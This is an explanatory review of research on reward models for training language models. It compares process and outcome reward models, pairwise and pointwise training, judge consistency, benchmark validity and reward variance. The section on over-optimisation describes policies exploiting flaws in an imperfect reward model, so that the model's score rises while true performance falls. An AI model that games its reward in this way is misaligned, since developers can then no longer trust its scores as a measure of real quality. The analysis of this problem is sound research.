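Noise doesn't explain the generative PRM's results so easily, since that model was robust to it in mathematics. Lee and colleagues blame the way its training data was filtered. To pass the filter, a check has to match the label on every step, which is harder for longer solutions. If QwQ-32B agreed with each label 90% of the time, independently, 59% of its checks would pass on a sound five-step solution and only 12% on a sound twenty-step one.

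The filter did remove long solutions. The team measured the mismatch in length between training and test solutions with the Wasserstein distance, which here is roughly the average number of steps by which lengths in one set would have to change to match those in the other. The distance from the test set was 0.2 for the unfiltered training solutions, 0.5 for the generative ORM's training set and 3.1 for the generative PRM's. In engineering, the generative PRM's distance was 12.7. In mathematics, where the generative PRM did well, its training set was the closest of the three to the test set.

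Across the 14 domains, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller where this mismatch was larger, with a correlation of −0.625. But the mismatch is also large in domains with long solutions, such as engineering, so this may be the same pattern as the −0.608 correlation between gain and number of steps. The correlations can't show whether long solutions are inherently hard for this model or whether it was trained on too few of them.

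In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues relaxed the filter so that a check no longer had to find the error at exactly the labelled step. The share of checks that passed rose from 28.0% to 45.5%, not far below the generative ORM's 51.1%, which gave about 153,000 training checks instead of 94,156. The length mismatch fell by about a third, but best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, closing about a tenth of the gap to the generative ORM.

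The smaller training set is therefore not the main reason the generative PRM performs poorly. The remaining length mismatch could still matter. The evaluation criterion could also matter, because this model learns to stop and output "No" at the first error, even if the solution goes on to reach the right answer.

### Costs and other differences

The generative ORM led the comparison but was the slowest. It took 0.0571 seconds to score one solution, more than a hundred times as long as either discriminative model (0.0005 seconds). The generative PRM was faster, at 0.0306 seconds, because it stops at the first error it finds.

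Using the saving to generate more solutions per question probably wouldn't let a discriminative ORM catch up with the generative one. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, successive doublings from 1 to 16 solutions added 7.1, 4.4, 2.3 and 0.9 points to the discriminative ORM's accuracy. If the gains keep shrinking at that rate, its accuracy will level off at around 66%, below the 67.6% that the generative ORM reached with eight solutions.

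The generative models also learned from reasoning written by QwQ-32B, while the discriminative models learned only from labels of 0 and 1. QwQ-32B has more than twice as many parameters as the largest backbone, so some of the generative ORM's advantage over the discriminative ORM may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from writing out its checks. The best-of-N tables don't include QwQ-32B as a judge, a comparison that would have helped to settle this.

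Fine-tuning settings also differed between the discriminative and generative models, but this seems unlikely to have skewed the comparison. Each pair used settings from earlier work, and the discriminative models did about 2% worse with settings like those of the generative ones. Changing the PRMs' settings changed their best-of-16 accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.5 points.

Lee and colleagues turn their results into advice for developers:

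- Use a discriminative PRM when solutions are short, step labels are clean and speed matters.
- Use a generative ORM for long solutions or a mixture of subjects, if there is enough computing power.
- Use an ORM of either kind when labels are noisy.
- Use a generative model when training data are scarce.

The evidence strongly supports using the generative ORM to choose among answers to questions that have a checkable answer. The advice on noisy labels is less well supported, because the experiment corrupted step labels and so doesn't show how a faulty answer key would affect an ORM. None of the advice applies to finding errors in reasoning, since none of the tests involved locating a wrong step. Lee and colleagues have released the four models and their scores for the MMLU-Pro solutions, so other researchers could test this without retraining anything.

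In the earlier version of the paper, Lee and colleagues listed as a limitation that every task had a verifiable answer. The revision omits this limitation, but it still applies because the added tests also have answer keys.

All four models were trained on correctness labels, and the comparison included no pairwise reward model. One could have been trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the same set of 84,098, then included in the best-of-N test.

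## Pairwise against pointwise training on the same data

A Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions can learn from the same labels as an ORM, but its scores mean something different because training on pairs only teaches it to compare answers to the same prompt.

### Scores without a zero point

Take a trained Bradley-Terry model and add a number $b(x)$ to its score for every answer to prompt $x$. The number cancels from every comparison:

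$$\big(r(x,y_c)+b(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_r)+b(x)\big)=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

The predicted preferences and the loss stay the same even if $b(x)$ differs for every prompt. Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a raw score is not an absolute utility.

| | Score of better answer | Score of worse answer | Predicted preference for better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |
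| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |

The model fits both prompts equally well. But a cut-off that separates the two answers must lie between 4 and 5 for prompt 1 and between 0 and 1 for prompt 2, so no single cut-off works for both. With a cut-off of 3, both answers to prompt 1 pass and both answers to prompt 2 fail.

Statisticians usually fix the constant by requiring the scores to add up to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does. One such condition is enough if the comparisons link all the items. Preference data only compare answers to the same prompt, so every prompt needs its own condition. Subtracting each prompt's average score would meet this need, but a score of zero would then mean "average among these answers", and the best answer would get a positive score even if all of them were wrong.

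A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so its scores may be roughly comparable across similar prompts, but the loss doesn't ensure this. This determines which tests are suitable for a Bradley-Terry model without calibration.

| Test | Can it enter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two answers | yes | compares answers to one prompt |
| Pick the best of N answers | yes | compares answers to one prompt |
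| Judge a single answer right or wrong | no | needs a cut-off that works for every prompt |
| Find the first wrong step, or report none | no | needs a score that means "acceptable so far" |
| Decline the questions with the lowest scores | no | compares answers to different prompts |

The result of weighted voting depends on how the developer turns scores into weights. Suppose two sampled solutions end in £50 and score 1 each, while one ends in £40 and scores 3. If the scores themselves are the weights, £40 wins by 3 to 2. Adding 2 to every score would fit the preference data equally well, but £50 would then win by 6 to 5. Using $e^r$ as the weight, where $r$ is the score, avoids this problem because adding a constant to every score multiplies every total by the same factor, though the weights still aren't probabilities of correctness.

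*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer for uses that need a real probability, such as blocking unsafe answers. The simplest kind fits one rising curve that converts scores into probabilities. It can't correct the ordering in the example above, because any rising curve gives the worse answer to prompt 1 a higher probability than the better answer to prompt 2. To correct it, the layer would have to take the prompt into account and learn from labels on single answers. A test of the calibrated scores would then partly measure a second model trained on outcome labels.

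### Regression on ratings and on differences

Ignoring the constant can also be an advantage, if the ratings themselves contain one that has nothing to do with the answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, examine when this helps. (They are a different team from the one behind the fourteen-domain comparison.) They start with numerical ratings $r_{ij}$ of $N_a$ answers to each of $N_x$ prompts, and compare two ways of training a model $f$ on them. Value regression fits the ratings directly:

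$$\frac{1}{N_x N_a}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\big(f_{ij}-r_{ij}\big)^2.$$

Value difference regression fits the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt:

$$\frac{1}{N_x\binom{N_a}{2}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j<k}\big[(f_{ij}-f_{ik})-(r_{ij}-r_{ik})\big]^2.$$

$f_{ij}$ is the model's score for answer $j$ to prompt $i$. Both methods produce a model that scores one answer at a time, so they differ only in the loss. The difference loss needs little extra computation, because we can calculate the sum over all pairs from each answer's distance from the prompt's average.

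The main assumption is that the true rating is a sum of two parts,

$$r^*(x,a)=f^*(x,a)+b^*(x),$$

where the model is able to learn $f^*$, and $b^*$ is a disturbance that raises or lowers the ratings of all answers to a prompt equally. Raters might, for example, be harsher on some topics.

Suppose raters add one point for each worked step in an answer. On an easy prompt, answers with 1 and 2 steps get ratings of 6 and 7. On a hard prompt, where raters are harsher, answers with 3 and 4 steps get 4 and 5. The best straight line through all four ratings falls by 0.6 points per step, so a model that follows it picks the worse answer to both prompts. The difference between the two ratings within each prompt gives the correct value of one point per extra step.

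Lee and colleagues prove bounds on the error in the predicted differences between answers to the same prompt. If the developer chooses from a finite set $\mathcal F$ of scoring functions, the bounds are, leaving out constant factors,

$$\text{ratings: }\;\varepsilon+\Big(\frac{F^2+FR}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta},\qquad \text{differences: }\;\Big(\frac{F^2}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2+FR}{N}\Big)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

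$F$ is the largest score that any function in the set can give, $R$ is the largest possible rating, $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in the ratings, and $N$ is the total number of ratings. The bounds hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. The term $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the best available function. It comes from the disturbance and doesn't shrink with more data. Differencing removes $\varepsilon$ and divides the $FR$ term by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts.

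For linear models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, differencing still removes the bias but may increase the variance. Suppose a feature equals 2 for one answer in a hundred and 1 for the rest, and an answer's true rating is an unknown weight times this feature. Value regression can use every rating to estimate the weight. Differencing can estimate it only from pairs in which the feature differs, about 2% of all pairs. If there is no disturbance, discarding the rest of the information increases the variance with no benefit. So neither method is best for all linear models.

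### Experiments with the two losses

These are upper bounds, so a larger bound doesn't prove that a method does worse. Lee and colleagues checked the trade-off in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight sampled answers to each. Each answer belongs to one of two groups, and only the group affects its true value. The table shows the regret of value regression minus the regret of difference regression, where regret is the reward lost by choosing the answer the model scores highest instead of the best one. Positive numbers mean that difference regression did better. The size of the disturbance is given relative to the typical size of the true values.

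| Share of answers from the rarer group | No disturbance | Disturbance 0.5 | Disturbance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

Differencing fails badly when the data never include answers from both groups for the same prompt. Once even 2% of the answers come from the rarer group, it does almost no harm when there is no disturbance and helps a lot when there is a large one. In this simulation, differencing is the safer default unless nearly all the answers to each prompt come from the same group. A developer can also train on a mixture of the two losses and choose the proportions by testing on held-out prompts. This came close to the better method in every case outside the 0% row.

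The experiment on language-model answers used 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, including GSM8K, MATH and real chatbot conversations. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 1,000 answers to each prompt, and three existing reward models rated them. The team trained linear scorers on 800 prompts and used them to pick an answer to each of the other 200. With at least 64 rated answers per training prompt, differencing had lower regret for all three sets of ratings. With 512 rated answers per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

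That is far more answers per prompt than most preference datasets have. The source of the ratings may also have favoured differencing. Two of the three reward models are Skywork models trained on preference pairs, so their scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which differencing removes. Human ratings might be less affected by such constants.

A smaller experiment trained process reward models to guide a search through competition mathematics problems. The pointwise version learned to predict each step's estimated chance of success, and the pairwise version learned from pairs of steps with the Bradley-Terry loss. With a linear scorer, the pairwise version solved 16 of 100 test problems and the pointwise version solved 15. With a small neural network, they solved 13 and 10. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The pairwise version also learned only which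 step was better, not by how much, so the two versions differed in both their loss and the information they were trained on.

The theory covers squared differences, and Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry loss to future work. The cancellation of $b^*$ carries over directly to that loss, but the error bounds don't.

### Reading two answers together

In all these experiments, the trained model still scores each answer separately. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, also tested a model that reads both answers together. They trained reward models from one backbone, Tencent's Hunyuan-3, on feedback from users of a Chinese AI assistant. The feedback came in three forms:

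- Likes and dislikes of single answers.
- Regenerations, where the user asked for another answer. The team assumed that the later answer was better.
- Choices between two answers shown together.

The test has 800 pairs of answers from the assistant's logs. The label is the user's choice, and humans checked each pair. Guessing would score 50%, and ten human annotators averaged 82.7%.

| Model | Training feedback | Accuracy |
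|---|---|---|
| Pointwise generative | likes and dislikes | 52.8% |
| General-purpose reward model | mixed | 57.4% |
| Bradley-Terry | regenerations | 59.5% |
| Bradley-Terry | choices between two answers | 61.4% |
| Pairwise generative | regenerations | 76.9% |

Only the two models trained on regenerations share both a backbone and a type of feedback. Of the two, the pairwise model leads by 17.4 points, a gap much too large to be due to chance on 800 pairs. The type of preference feedback matters far less, since the two Bradley-Terry models differ by only 1.9 points.

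Hong and colleagues call two of their formulations generative, but these models return the probability of a verdict token without writing an assessment first, so the pairwise model's lead can't come from written reasoning. It may lead because it receives both answers at once. But the Bradley-Terry model also replaces the backbone's word predictions with a new classification layer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

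The pointwise model's poor result is weak evidence against pointwise training, because the model also learned from a different kind of feedback. A like or dislike depends on the user's mood and the topic as well as the answer, and these influences resemble the disturbance in Lee and colleagues' theory. Comparing two answers in the same conversation cancels much of their effect. To find out whether the loss or the feedback caused the gap, the team would need numerical ratings of both answers in each pair.

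The test also suits the pairwise model. Some of its pairs come from regenerations, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising the second attempt, without judging quality. Recognising it is presumably easier when the model sees both answers. All the data come from one platform. Every item is a choice between two answers, so the result doesn't show how well any of the models would judge one answer alone.

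Other comparisons using the same backbone have found smaller or mixed differences. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which compares pictures of vehicles instead of text, reports 95% accuracy for a model that reads both pictures together and 91% for one that scores them separately and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for J1, a family of judges with pairwise and pointwise versions.

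| Judge | Test | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-8B | PPE Correctness | 59.2 | 53.8 |
| J1-Llama-8B | JudgeBench | 42.0 | 57.7 |
| J1-Llama-70B | PPE Correctness | 72.9 | 65.0 |
| J1-Llama-70B | JudgeBench | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The score of 42.0 is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. This may be because the scoring rule gives credit only when a judge is right with the answers in both orders, which would be easier for a pointwise judge.

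Reading answers together may help partly because the judge applies the same standard to both. Hu and colleagues tested this with a pointwise judge, Qwen3-Max. Its score on *RewardBench 2* was 76.7 when it rated each answer directly and 79.8 when it first wrote criteria from the prompt alone and applied them to every answer. Writing separate criteria for each answer gave 78.8, so about a third of the gain came from using the same criteria for every answer.

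### The cost of comparing every pair

Scoring $n$ answers separately takes $n$ evaluations, while comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$, each involving two answers. For 16 answers, a pairwise judge makes 120 comparisons and reads each answer 15 times, while a pointwise model reads each answer once. Running each pair in both orders doubles both of the judge's numbers.

The extra work of comparing answers matters most in reinforcement learning, where the policy may generate a group of answers to every prompt at every training step. As Hu and colleagues point out, the developer must then compare the answers in each group and convert the results into one reward per answer.

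Finding only one good answer may take fewer comparisons. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) analyses a round robin, in which every answer is compared with every other and the one with the most wins is chosen. Suppose three of eight answers are acceptable, and the judge is always right when it compares an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. Each acceptable answer wins at least five comparisons and each unacceptable one at most four, so the winner is acceptable however the judge decides the other pairs. With the same judge, a knockout tournament also produces an acceptable winner, but it needs only seven comparisons instead of 28. The extra comparisons help mainly because real judges make mistakes, and one mistake can eliminate the best answer from a knockout.

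For groups of five or more, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on software-engineering agents, uses a Swiss-style schedule with a limited number of rounds, as in chess tournaments, and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The last two rows of the table apply the paper's formula to larger groups.

| Answers | All pairs | Swiss-style schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 20 |
| 16 | 120 | 48 |
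| 64 | 2,016 | 256 |

The fitted scores are relative to the group, so they have no zero point either. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on reward models for image generation, notes that skipping some comparisons has another drawback, because an answer's reward then depends on which other answers it is compared with.

A model can also read the whole group at once, as in Yu, Zeng and colleagues' *RewardAnything* (2025), where the reward model writes out its reasoning and then scores and ranks all the answers. *IRPM* (2026) and *CE-RM* instead use preference pairs to train generative models that score one answer at a time, which keeps the compute proportional to the number of answers. *CE-RM* gives each assessment of the preferred answer a reward equal to the share of the rejected answer's assessments that gave a lower score. Because this reward depends only on which score is higher, this stage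 of training doesn't determine what a score of 7 out of 10 means.

### Inconsistent orderings

Comparing every pair of answers doesn't guarantee a ranking. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) states that the results form a ranking if and only if no three answers form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce many cycles. Suppose eight answers have a true order and the judge gets each pair wrong 10% of the time, independently. Any three answers form a cycle with probability $0.9^2\times0.1+0.1^2\times0.9=0.09$. Eight answers contain 56 groups of three, so the judge produces about five cycles on average. Real judges probably make fewer mistakes on answers that are far apart in quality, so they would produce fewer cycles.

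Judging each pair in both orders deals with a different kind of inconsistency, in which the verdict depends on the order of the answers. In a pilot study for *UXBench Pro*, swapping the answers changed the verdict in 9.3% of comparisons, although the average bias towards one position was small. Hong and colleagues therefore averaged the results from the two orders in their main evaluation of assistants. This gives each pair a single verdict, but the verdicts on three pairs can still form a cycle.

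A pairwise judge can produce a cycle without making a mistake. Suppose one reader ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A pairwise judge can reproduce all three majorities. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives the answers equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. The judge describes these readers more accurately, but its verdicts don't identify a best answer.

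The developer then needs a rule for breaking or accepting the tie. *BlitzRank* (2026) gives answers in a cycle the same rank. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes maximal lotteries, which pick an answer at random, with probabilities set so that a majority would not, on average, prefer any other way of choosing. With these three readers, each answer would have a one-in-three chance of being picked.

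Some developers train both pairwise and pointwise models and use them differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of conversational characters, trains both from Llama 3.1 70B on the same preference data, but uses only the pointwise model's scores to guide reinforcement learning. Both models then evaluate the resulting policy, so a policy that has learned to exploit one of them is less likely to do well on both.

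## Judging a reward model by the policy it trains

Step labels, preference pairs and answer keys each suit some reward models better than others. One proposal avoids all three by training a copy of the same starting policy on each reward model and comparing the resulting policies. This could work for ORMs, PRMs and pairwise judges, because each can supply rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that the real goal is an effective policy, which often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model.

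Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run the "gold-standard" test of a reward model but say it is prohibitively expensive. A cheaper benchmark can replace it only if its scores predict the results of training.

### How well benchmarks predict training results

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for this purpose. It measures 12 metrics in 12 domains, using both human choices between answers and pairs of answers in which one is verifiably correct. To find out which metrics matter, they ran the whole training process with real reward models and collected people's preferences among the trained policies on a large crowdsourcing platform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy correlates at all with the performance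 of the policy it trains.

Malik and colleagues published enough detail to check this for several benchmarks. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. For each reward model, they report the best checkpoint across several training settings.

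| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu models, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

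"Familiar" means the reward model's training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so values in one column can't be compared with values in the other.

The paper doesn't give a correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results, but its scores for the individual models imply the following values.

| Benchmark | All 17 models | Without the worst model | Nine good Tulu-based models |
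|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.32 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.78 | 0.08 | −0.44 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | 0.21 | −0.26 |

The strong correlations in the first column depend almost entirely on the worst of the deliberately bad models, which ruined the policy. Without that model, the correlations are weak. In the last column, none is distinguishable from zero, because with nine points a correlation must be about 0.67 or more in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level.

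A developer can therefore use these benchmarks to identify a terrible reward model, but they are little help in choosing among several decent ones. The tasks used to test the policies may also not have left room for a better reward model to raise the score. The nine good reward models differ by 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained on them with PPO differ by only 1.2 points, and a policy trained by DPO on the same preference data, without a separate reward model, scored 60.3.

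These results are compatible with those of Frick and colleagues, who measured success by human preferences. Malik and colleagues used standard tests of skills, and a benchmark could predict one measure better than the other.

### Reward models from a different lineage

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, also had the highest best-of-16 score. But PPO with this model raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, to 54.5.

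Malik and colleagues trained three reward models on the same two preference datasets, at the same learning rate and for one epoch. One started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same model as the policy. The other two started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was the wrong starting point for training this policy.

| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
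| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

The Llama-based models were better at choosing among the policy's answers but much worse at training it. Both tests started from the same policy, so the Llama-based models can't simply have been bad at judging Tulu's answers. Perhaps training leads the policy to write answers unlike those in the best-of-16 test, and these models judge the new answers badly. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text by the model they were built from, but they didn't test whether this causes the training failure.

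Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both start from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training, so sharing a pretrained model is not enough to avoid the problem. The evidence comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models, but the gap is large and remained when the team changed the training settings.

If a PRM built from Qwen and a preference model built from Llama each trained a Llama policy, the preference model might produce the better policy because it shares that policy's lineage rather than because of its type. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the published reward model.

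### Equal accuracy, different speeds

Two reward models can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy at very different speeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model's scores for the starting policy's answers have low variance, policy-gradient training raises both the reward model's score and the true reward slowly.

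The reason is easiest to see for a policy that chooses among a few complete answers. Let $\theta_y$ be the number that sets how likely answer $y$ is, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Policy-gradient training moves each number in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the average score. If every score is close to the average, every change is small. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't reveal how far apart they are.

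Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C with equal probability, and their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The average true reward is 0.5. The table shows the effect of one training step with each of three invented reward models, at a learning rate of 1.

| Reward model | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance | True reward after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1, 0.5, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.555 |
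| Narrow | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.502 |
| Swapped | 0.9, 1, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.202 | 0.547 |

Wide and Narrow are equally accurate, but the update with Narrow is 25 times smaller. Swapped incorrectly ranks B above A, yet it improves the policy far more in this step than Narrow does, because it clearly separates A and B from C. A more accurate reward model is therefore not necessarily a better teacher, which is one of the two main implications Razin and colleagues draw from their theorem.

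The other is that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. For example, one reward model might score four answers, in increasing order of quality, as 0, 0.6, 0.95 and 1, while another scores them as 0, 0.05, 0.4 and 1. Both rank all four correctly. For a weak policy that writes only the first two answers, equally often, the scores have a variance of 0.09 under the first model and 0.0006 under the second. For a strong policy that writes only the last two, equally often, the two variances are swapped. A ranking of the reward models that ignores the policy therefore can't be right for both policies.

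The training algorithm can also change the result. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) draws several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains A, B and C once each, Wide and Narrow both give adjusted rewards of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so their difference in speed disappears.

But GRPO can't create a difference where all the rewards are equal. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time and GRPO draws five solutions. There is a 77% chance that all five are wrong, in which case a reward for the final answer gives no information about how to improve. A PRM might still give the five solutions different scores. Process rewards could therefore speed up training on hard problems even if the PRM were no more accurate than an ORM.

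### Over-optimisation and the penalty for drift

When a policy trains on an imperfect reward model, the score that model gives it can keep rising after its true performance has begun to fall. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) links this to reward models that generalise poorly or rely on spurious correlations, flaws the policy can exploit. Cobbe et al. and the RewardMATH team saw a similar effect in best-of-N selection.

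Developers usually discourage this by penalising drift from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. For a given prompt, the best policy under this objective has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. A small $\beta$ allows the policy to exploit small differences in score.

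The next table applies this formula to the same three reward models and gives the policy's true reward once training is complete.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Wide | Narrow | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Swapped produces a better policy than Narrow with a penalty of 0.3, but a worse one with a penalty of 0.05. The Swapped column also shows over-optimisation. At first, the policy improves by avoiding C, but as the penalty shrinks it increasingly chooses B over A, until the true reward is back at 0.5. Meanwhile, the average score from Swapped rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

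Comparing reward models at one penalty can therefore give the opposite result from comparing them at another. Stopping early has a similar effect, because Swapped improves the policy mostly at the start of training. Malik and colleagues use the best checkpoint from each run, so their results can't show how well their reward models work under long training. A developer with a reliable test can also choose the best checkpoint, but this is much harder in open-ended tasks, where developers rely on a reward model because they lack such a test.

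Over-optimisation also suggests summarising benchmark results with a pessimistic score instead of an average. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* cites evidence that pessimistic scores better predict the performance of the trained policy. A reward model that scores 95%, 95% and 50% in three domains has the same average as one that scores 80% in each, but training may push the policy towards the kind of answer on which the first model is no more accurate than chance.

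### Process and outcome rewards on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues found little difference between policies trained with a PRM and those trained with an ORM. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report a much larger gap in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and changed only the reward.

| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.73% |
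| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| Half process, half outcome | 57.40% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% |
| No training | 33.13% |

The untrained model answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, so the gains over its 33.13% don't come from the rewards alone. The direct answering doesn't affect the ten-point gap between the process and outcome rewards.

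However, the experiment's process reward came from a program, not a process reward model. The program compared the policy's calculations with those in the human-written solution and gave a reward equal to the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The process-only policy therefore learned from a full worked solution to every problem, usually including the calculation that produces the answer, while the outcome reward used only the final answer.

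This reward can also penalise valid reasoning. In the kennel problem, suppose the reference solution works out the daily food for each breed (15 kg and 6 kg), adds them to get 21 kg and multiplies by 7 to get 147 kg. A solution that instead finds the weekly food for each breed (105 kg and 42 kg) and adds them is also correct, but it earns only 1/3 because only its last step matches the reference. A solution that follows the reference but gets the final multiplication wrong earns 3/4.

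The process-only policy's reasoning was worse in some ways. On 45 questions, Palandye and colleagues checked whether the reasoning contained contradictions or unsupported jumps, how much its length differed from the reference's, and how many of its steps would earn the process reward.

| Reward | Valid reasoning | Difference in length, in steps | Steps that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 22% | 6.49 | 64% |
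| 90% process, 10% outcome | 60% | 3.49 | 84% |
| Outcome only | 40% | 3.64 | 77% |
| No training | 56% | 3.00 | 79% |

The process-only policy did worse than the outcome-only policy even on the measure it was rewarded for, though 45 questions is a small sample. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that process-only training produces more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference.

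Each accuracy figure comes from a single training run, so Palandye and colleagues describe the ten-point gap as indicative, not statistically confirmed. They suspect that the mixture with 10% process reward did worse than outcome reward alone because the two signals conflicted. But different random seeds might also produce a difference of a few points, and the experiment can't rule that out.

The result suggests that detailed rewards derived from worked solutions can help a very small model reach correct answers. It doesn't show that a learned PRM would do the same, because the program that checked the calculations had access to the reference solution.

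### A learned process reward for data analysis

In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) used a learned PRM to train an agent that writes and runs code to analyse data. Their 4-billion-parameter model, DataPRM, can run its own code to check a step. It scores a correct step as 1, a correctable error as 0.5 and an irrecoverable error as 0. Correctable errors get partial credit because an agent may have to try a wrong column name, for example, before it finds the right one.

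The agent, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two tests of data analysis. It beat a version trained with outcome rewards alone. Half of its reward was the average of DataPRM's step scores, and the other half was the outcome reward. The outcome also replaced DataPRM's score for the last step when the two disagreed, so it had 60% of the weight in a five-step run. The experiment therefore supports adding a PRM to outcome rewards but doesn't test replacing them with one.

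The training curves suggest why the mixture helped. With outcome rewards alone, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and the reward stopped rising. With the mixture, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept growing. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts also rose only with the mixture. Each group had only four attempts, so it would have been common for all four to succeed or all four to fail. Step scores can distinguish attempts in such a group even though their outcome rewards are equal, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the difference.

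DataPRM also brought in knowledge from larger models, since DeepSeek-V3.2 assigned the final step labels it was trained on. The outcome-only agent had no such help during this stage of training. The PRM also has to run at every step of every attempt, using compute that the outcome-only agent could have used for more attempts or longer training.

### The same computing budget

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, count this cost. They split the computing used in training into three parts:

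$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{learning}} + C_{\text{reward}}.$$

Search is generating answers, learning is updating the policy, and reward is running any reward model. When total compute is roughly fixed, a reward model that uses a lot of it leaves less for search and learning. In the experiments with a 3-billion-parameter policy, the real PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is more than twice the size of the policy.

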